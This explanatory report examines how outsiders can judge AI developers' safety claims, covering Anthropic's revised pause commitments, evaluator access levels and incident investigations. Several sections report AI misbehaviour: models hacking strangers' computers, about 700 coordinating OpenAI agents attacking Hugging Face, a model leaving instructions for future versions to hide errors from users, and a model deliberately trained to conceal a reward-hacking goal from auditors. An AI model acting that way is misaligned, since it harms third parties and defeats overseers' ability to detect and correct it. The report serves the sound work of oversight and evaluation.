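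After the verdict, Alfred Lin, who had led the investment, wrote that Sequoia had reviewed its due diligence and concluded "that we had been deliberately misled and lied to" (Mathews, 2023). Sequoia also promised to have a Big Four firm audit the start-ups it was considering, according to PYMNTS's *Sequoia Capital Loses $150M in FTX Collapse*. That would be an improvement, though such audits can fail, as EY's did when it approved Wirecard's accounts.

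Nobody has shown how much the charitable purpose mattered to Sequoia. In September 2022 the firm published an admiring profile that credited Bankman-Fried with a "savior complex". But according to the profile, a plan for an app where people could do anything with their money excited the partners during his pitch. Investors have made similar mistakes about companies with no noble purpose, such as Nate.

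FTX's grantees have disclosed less about their checks. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) explained that his lawyers had advised him not to speak publicly, and that Mintz, a law firm investigating for the charity Effective Ventures, had also opposed it. He also said it would have helped to know that FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. He was an unpaid adviser to FTX's charitable fund in 2022 and could have asked who the chief financial officer was.

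Halperin (2023), who led the Mintz investigation, reports that investigators reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud at FTX. The UK's Charity Commission was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets. Neither conclusion settles whether the charity should have looked harder at FTX before accepting its money.

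### When a mission is real evidence

A mission can be good evidence of sincerity if it leads a company to do something expensive that an insincere company would avoid, which economists call a costly signal. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety. She thinks a sincere company would have a 60% chance of delaying a profitable product, and an insincere one a 20% chance. A delay would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise her belief that the company is sincere to 75%. If the delay also brought good publicity, so that half of insincere companies would do it, the ratio would be 1.2 and her belief should rise only to about 55%.

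It also matters who pays. FTX's donations looked like a costly signal, but prosecutors alleged that some of the money belonged to its customers.

### Amodei and Calvin on Anthropic's record

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an argument from costly acts in October 2026. The press had obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objected that the bill would override important state laws in exchange for weak enforcement, and quoted a milder critic who found it "pretty reasonable". Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the section on state laws. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic still wasn't addressing the central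 issue. Amodei answered two days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.

thezvi reproduces Calvin's list of nine actions that he thought were at odds with Anthropic's image, and summarises Amodei's answers:

- Amodei called four of them ordinary business. They were an in-house chip design team, computing deals worth $500 billion, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research.
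- He defended two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. It had also written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company.
- He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three matters better: the draft bill, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed incidents of Claude hacking strangers on a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

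Before turning to Calvin's points, Amodei listed nine actions of his own that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each, and some of those motives are easy to think of.

| Action | Cost to Anthropic | Possible self-interested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other state laws | Political risk | The laws bind rivals too |
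| Put strict biological safeguards on its models | Frustrated biologists; rivals advertise looser rules | Avoids blame for an attack |
| Limited Mythos-class models to selected partners from February to June | Much of a several-month lead | Publicity |
| Called for government power to block models | Intense criticism | The power would cover rivals too |
| Took a public stand against the US Department of War in February | Could have seriously damaged the company | Appeals to some staff and customers |
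| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Slows Chinese rivals |
| Refused to sell to companies controlled from China | Lost sales | Makes its models harder to copy |
| Published long reports about AI risks | Staff time | Reputation |
| Contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | Goodwill |

The February dispute is probably the strongest evidence. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amodei wouldn't compromise on the company's "red lines" on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company interested only in profit would probably have given a government customer what it wanted. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* reports that a judge granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that when it refused.

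Anthropic also gave up a large part of its lead by delaying Mythos for four months. By October, it was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Supporting regulation is weaker evidence, because a company gives up less when its competitors face the same rules. Anthropic's June proposal would at least have exempted smaller developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, and only if they trained very large models.

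A reputation for safety also brings in money, which offsets some of the costs. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits that reputation with helping Anthropic win business customers. thezvi accepted that the nine actions had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought other considerations had forced it to take several of them.

Both men also chose their examples. A large company makes hundreds of important decisions a year, and a critic or a chief executive could find nine that suit his case at almost any such company. A fairer test would count how often each side won in all the disagreements between Anthropic's safety and commercial staff over a year, but outsiders don't have that record.

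Calvin's complaint about the abandoned commitment is especially relevant to costly signals. A promise to stop requires little of a company until the time comes to stop, and Anthropic has now withdrawn its promise. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a harsher standard, arguing that people who build a technology they think might destroy humanity must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that push them to build it. By that standard, a few months' delay is a small sacrifice.

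Amodei's list is still some evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety. It gives little idea of what they would do if caution threatened their place among the leading developers, since he argues that Anthropic's strategy works far better if the company stays among them.

### Sincere companies can be wrong

Suppose a reader's confidence that a company is sincere rises from 50% to 90%. She thinks the company's claim that its model is safe has a 60% chance of being true if the company is sincere and a 50% chance if it isn't. Her confidence in the claim should then rise only from 55% to 59%. Sincerity makes little difference here because the main danger is that the company doesn't know whether its model is safe. It would matter more for a claim about the company's own practices, such as how long it tested the model, because the company knows the answer and a false claim could only come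 from lying or carelessness.

Sincerity may even make a company less critical of itself. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. He offers no data, and the licensing experiments give his argument little support.

Anthropic also attracts people who share its aims. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. These employees might object quickly to a careless decision, as Alameda's employees did, or they might trust the company's safety methods too readily. There is no good study of which happens more often.

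The letter to Congress illustrates the difference between caring about safety and being right about it. A company can give up months of its lead for safety and still misjudge why its model attacked strangers' computers. In October, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report on its models' risks, though it agreed that the risk was low. Nothing on Amodei's list helps settle whether those methods were good enough.

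Anthropic also made a costly delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the next model's security and alignment. The extra time may well make the model safer, but outsiders would need to test it to find out.

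## What happens when the proof is always due later?

Outsiders can't test a model that Anthropic hasn't finished training. Other technical claims can go untested for much longer, because the test that would settle them is always due later. Companies often have honest reasons for this delayed proof.

### Good reasons for late proof

A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to go from the laboratory to approval, so nobody expects trial results in the second year. A company that publishes how its invention works may help competitors copy it. Some harms are too rare for ordinary experience to reveal, so an engineer who says that a reactor will have a serious accident less than once in 100,000 years can't show this by running the reactor.

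A company whose technology doesn't work can give the same reasons for delay as one whose technology does, so outsiders learn little from them. They learn more by asking how much each reason excuses. Long development explains the lack of a finished product, but not the lack of intermediate results. Salon's *Why “stealth research” is the bane of scientific inquiry* points out that a company can set up outside tests in a way that prevents reverse engineering, so trade secrets don't excuse refusing them. A company with too few accidents to draw conclusions from will usually have some near misses to report.

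### How fast silence should lower belief

Suppose a true claim would lead to public proof with probability h in any given year, and a false one never would. Each year without proof then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 − h. After n silent years,

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − h)ⁿ

For a reader who starts at even odds, this gives:

| Chance of proof each year if the claim is true | Belief after 1 silent year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
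|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 14% | 3% |
| 15% | 46% | 31% | 16% |
| 5% | 49% | 44% | 37% |

A company with no proof can still argue about h without producing any evidence about the technology. If it persuades people that proof of this kind takes decades, five years without proof will lower their belief to 44% instead of 14%.

A reader who is unsure about h can also move towards the company's view of it. Say she thinks 30% and 5% are equally likely. After five silent years, she should give the claim about a 32% chance of being true. But if it is true, there is now an 82% chance that h is 5%, because at 30% proof would probably have arrived by then. People who still believe the company will therefore tend to be more convinced than before that proof takes a long time.

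The formula assumes that nobody would expose a false claim. If outsiders would expose one with probability k each year, each silent year multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − h)/(1 − k), so silence raises those odds whenever k is larger than h. This may be the case for a public company that short sellers are investigating, but k is probably close to zero at a private company with strict confidentiality agreements.

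Readers can protect themselves by taking h from similar products at other companies, or by getting the company to name a date in advance. A missed date isn't conclusive, since good projects run late too. If half of sound projects and all unsound ones miss each deadline, three misses in a row should lower a reader's belief that the project is sound from 50% to 11%.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. In a simple example, sellers' products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and sellers can prove their scores for free. If buyers assume that a silent seller is average, every seller above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so every seller above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by publishing.

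The argument depends on several conditions, and delayed proof usually violates at least one of them. One condition is that disclosure does the seller little harm. If a seller loses the equivalent of 20 points by publishing, because competitors learn from it, everyone below 40 stays silent and buyers value them all at 20. A seller with a score of 39 then has an honest reason to stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from a seller with a score of 1.

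Buyers also have to know that the seller has the evidence. Otherwise, a seller whose tests went badly can hide among those still waiting for results. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that a seller has finished its tests, they should value a silent seller at about 41. If the chance is 90%, that value falls to about 24. A company therefore benefits if it can keep describing its tests as unfinished.

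The evidence has to be hard to fake, unlike the reports that Theranos sent to Walgreens. Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't suspicious enough of players who withheld their scores.

Salon applied the disclosure argument to LaMDA, a language model that Google had not let outsiders test. The magazine took Google's reluctance as a sign that the model was more limited than the company wanted people to think. By contrast, anyone could try OpenAI's GPT-3, and a tester soon got it to output a prediction that the New York Giants would beat the Brooklyn Dodgers to the World Cup. The inference about LaMDA was reasonable but fairly weak, because Google had another motive for refusing. Even a very capable chatbot would have embarrassed the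 company if it insulted people.

### Stealth research

In February 2015, eight months before the first newspaper exposé of Theranos, John Ioannidis of Stanford University criticised the company in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for "stealth research", his term for making scientific claims without letting other scientists review the work. Theranos was then more than eleven years old. Suppose a reader had started out 50% confident in the company's claims, and let h be the chance in any year that true claims would be publicly proven. After eleven years without public proof, her confidence should have fallen to 2% if she thought h was 30%, but only to 36% if she thought it was 5%.

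Ioannidis's complaint was about more than one company. *Metabolic profiling*, a paper on technologies that measure many small molecules in blood, summarises his concern that people can't tell which evidence to trust when possibly ground-breaking ideas are mixed with aggressive announcements and media hype. He later called for peer-reviewed articles to be required for technologies meant to affect health care at large.

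In 2019 Ioannidis and two colleagues looked at health start-ups valued at more than $1 billion and found that most had published little or no influential peer-reviewed research. *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention* searched for evidence from ten companies and found nothing that met its criteria for seven of them. The other three had nine publications between them, of which only four tested clinical outcomes or checked a product against another one. Funding had no direct link with the number of publications. Constant Therapy Health and Beynex each had two publications, although the first had raised €29.3 million and the second €0.1 million.

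Ten companies are too few to support broad conclusions about a sector in which, according to *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, more than 1,900 US start-ups have raised over $77 billion since 2011. The lack of a published paper also doesn't prove that a product fails, and reviewers seldom test products themselves. But *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of start-ups that use AI to detect illness from people's voices, cites a finding that publishing has no effect on a start-up's valuation. If that is right, investors don't value start-ups less for not publishing, so start-ups have little reason to pay for a study.

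The incentives can be better in other markets. Many companies that sell blood profiling to researchers have made peer-reviewed papers part of their business strategy. Their customers are scientists who read the papers, and a competitor can't easily copy or buy independent validation.

### Years without a disaster

Outsiders assessing AI safety claims are often waiting for a disaster instead of a proof, so each year without a disaster counts slightly in the company's favour. Suppose an unsafe developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a visible disaster and a safe one has no chance. Five years without a disaster should then raise a reader's belief that the developer is safe from 50% to only about 52.5%. If the reader assumes nothing about the size of the risk, those five years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 45%.

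Even that calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers keep replacing their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely, based partly on the company's experience with earlier models. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that new abilities may become apparent only after it releases a model, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

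Direct tests can be late too. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high, so Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

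Smaller incidents provide evidence faster. If an unsafe developer had a serious near miss in half of all years and a safe one in a tenth, five years without a near miss should raise the probability that a developer is safe from 50% to 95%. This works only if the developer notices near misses and reports them. It also requires years without near misses, and 2026 doesn't qualify because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

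### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can promise to stop if it can't make future models safe, instead of proving in advance that they will be. Outsiders can't check such a promise until it falls due, and the developer may change it before then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is a well-documented example because Anthropic publishes the old versions and a list of changes.

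Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures can't keep up. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more.

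The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records what happened next.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a case that models are far enough from dangerous thresholds; moved full assessments from every three months to every six | Tests went out of date, and the schedule rushed the testers |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests by the time it built models at the current level | Thresholds don't fall neatly into levels |
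| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk |
| February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause whatever competitors do | One company can't keep the risk low alone |
| April and July 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research | The wording was ambiguous and hard to apply |

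The March 2025 change is the clearest case of a promise revised just before it fell due. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025. Under the old promise, it would have had to define the tests for ASL-4 by about then.

The commitment to pause lasted longer. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the version that replaced it nine months later the most significant update yet.

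Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Besides the ambiguous tests, it cited slow government action and the concern that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

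Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old commitment with the company's own plans and, separately, stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence of a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met, and outsiders will usually know even less.

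### What critics objected to

The argument about competitors has merit, since a pause by one developer may achieve little, but it wasn't new in 2026. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't provide the strongest safeguards alone, and hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. It could have written that condition into the pause commitment in 2023. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but people who read the words "public commitment" could reasonably expect something firmer than a plan.

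In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. In a second post, he wrote that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also passed on an objection to the argument from ambiguous tests, that if Anthropic can't tell whether its models have reached a level that would trigger a pause, that is itself a reason for concern.

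The revision is moderate evidence against Anthropic's sincerity. Suppose a sincere developer would have a 40% chance of weakening such a promise after learning how hard it was to keep, and an insincere one a 70% chance. A reader who initially thought the developer was 50% likely to be sincere should lower that estimate to about 36%. She also loses the chance to see the developer keep the promise when doing so required a real sacrifice, which would have been better evidence.

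It is also hard to hold other developers to their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them. Some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment unless the company lists its changes and the reasons for them, as Anthropic at least does.

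California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a vaguer framework is harder to violate.

### The threshold that arrived

Proof has since come due for one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research and so could make every other danger arrive sooner. In February 2026, Anthropic defined it as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. On 8 July, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them.

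METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after that change. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When the figure is so close to the threshold, the answer can depend on the threshold's exact wording.

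Anthropic's statements to investors changed within about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced in another filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

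Benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, so it makes sense to act on a forecast. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left out most of the evidence METR found most informative, at Anthropic's request. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said explaining the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. He promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

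At the threshold, Anthropic's current plan calls for comprehensive records of its AI development, ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports, but it doesn't require a pause. The 2025 version would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable before it trained or deployed a model capable of catastrophic harm.

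Anthropic has kept some of its smaller promises early. In February 2026 it set a goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic did the comparison itself, but it had named the date and the standard in advance, so an outsider with access to both sets of findings could check whether it succeeded.

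## How much of an AI developer's work can outside evaluators see?

Developers hold the evidence for most AI safety claims, including Anthropic's claims about its biological safeguards. In 2026 they began showing outside evaluators much more of it, but each developer still decides how much to show.

### From a chat window to the training records

With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Anyone with a ChatGPT account has it. Before a release, evaluators sometimes get a more useful version, in which the developer may switch off the filters that block dangerous requests or supply a "helpful-only" model that doesn't refuse them. This shows evaluators what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards. They may also be able to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can help them tell whether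 a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it held back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this access as black-box.

Grey-box access also gives evaluators some information from inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, she could calculate the chance of that reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words. She would still have to think of the reply herself, and a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways.

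White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Charnock and colleagues also include the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. An evaluator can use fine-tuning to test whether a dangerous skill the model doesn't display is easy to bring out.

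Even the full set of weights doesn't show how the company trained the model. John Steidley of Palisade Research has argued that outsiders need training data and test logs to establish, for example, whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Training records can also show behaviour that outsiders might never see in the finished product. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

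By reading a developer's documents and talking to its staff, outside evaluators can find problems they wouldn't have thought to look for. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared an unredacted copy and a draft critique by one of its own teams. It also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff "help you find your blind spots".

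### What the levels leave to trust

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
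|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

At AL1, the evaluator has to take the company's word for almost everything except the outputs she sees. At AL2, she may see the company's internal test results and details of its safeguards, but she has limited means of checking them against the model. AL3 lets her check much more, but only for the model she has been given, and the company could be running a stronger one internally without telling her.

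Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that cover the company as well as its models. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3, they take even less for granted. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, so every conclusion below that level depends partly on the company's honesty.

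Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so even the best audit possible today would leave some room for a dishonest company to mislead the auditors.

Developers have sound reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and that someone who knows how the safeguards fail could leak that knowledge or use it. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, and Charnock and colleagues think AI companies probably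 could too. Having evaluators work on the developer's own computers removes some of the risk.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

The best-known experiment on whether access changes what evaluators find comes from Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

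The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates a model's answers during training, even where the scoring was faulty. The researchers made up 52 faults, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing these faults, taught it to exploit many of them, and trained it not to reveal its goal. The four teams knew none of this and had three days.

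Three teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data. All three found the hidden goal, using interpretability tools (methods for interpreting a model's internal activity), searches of the data, and tricks to make the model's outputs reveal the goal. The fourth team did not find it, and could only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence for looking inside models. The experiment supports broader access, but it can't show which part of the access mattered, because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data. Searching the data probably helped a lot, since it contained documents describing the faults the model had learned to exploit. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.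 The experiment also had only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

Seth and Sankarapu also cite tests of linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At the 95% rate, passing the probe gives a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of honesty (0.99 / 0.05), compared with at most 7 for a clean audit under Gujarat's reformed system. But researchers need examples of deception to build and test a probe, and it may miss deception unlike those examples. Evaluators also need the activations, which current laws don't entitle them to.

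### A week or two before release

Access is of little use unless evaluators have time to design tests, fix the ones that don't work, and rerun tests when a result looks odd. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published testing times up to April 2026.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
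| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Recent tests typically lasted one or two weeks, according to a list that an AI model compiled and miclchen only spot-checked. Individual entries could be wrong, and the list leaves out tests whose length nobody published, but most entries quote the developer's or evaluator's own report.

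Under the EU code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. None of these tests lasted that long, though METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. It received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

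A longer test before release would miss what happens earlier. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including some at Apollo, think outside observers stationed at OpenAI could have prevented the attack. METR had already tried separating its reviews from product launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal model, with the raw chain of thought, and information about how the developer used and monitored AI internally.

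### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It had planned a two-day visit at the end of July but invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

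The extra visits changed what the researchers understood. About 1,200 AI agents (copies of models working on tasks by themselves) had been exchanging messages, many containing the word "PHASEONE". The researchers first thought this meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was a name for an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They had also told OpenAI that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set.

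By the end, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have about eight minutes for each transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. The researchers therefore left much of the reading to other AI agents. Mother Jones reported that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

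OpenAI also set the scope, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July but excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The researchers could explain how about 700 agents came to join the attack, but not judge whether staff should have stopped the tests when they first noticed suspicious activity on 27 June.

METR has since asked that outside experts also be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They could then test an explanation by changing one detail and seeing whether the model misbehaves again.

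### METR inside Anthropic

METR has its broadest access at Anthropic. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it carried out a round of risk assessment between August and October 2026. Its work that autumn included reviewing two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access".

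Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The last exclusion could matter if a model's design affects how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

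Anthropic's other outside evaluators see less than METR does. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving the nonprofit more access afterwards.

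METR's access has already given it evidence that outsiders couldn't have obtained otherwise, such as the private figures behind its estimate of how much AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. But METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people reading everything an employee receives would spend most of their time keeping up. Krell has no special knowledge of the arrangement, but the investigation at OpenAI supports his point, since three people couldn't read the records of one incident without help.

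### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also embed independent evaluators and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, and UA.News and Transluce describe further terms.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it can examine | Limits |
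|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, with six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code, training data and reasoning, and versions of models saved during training | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | That run only |
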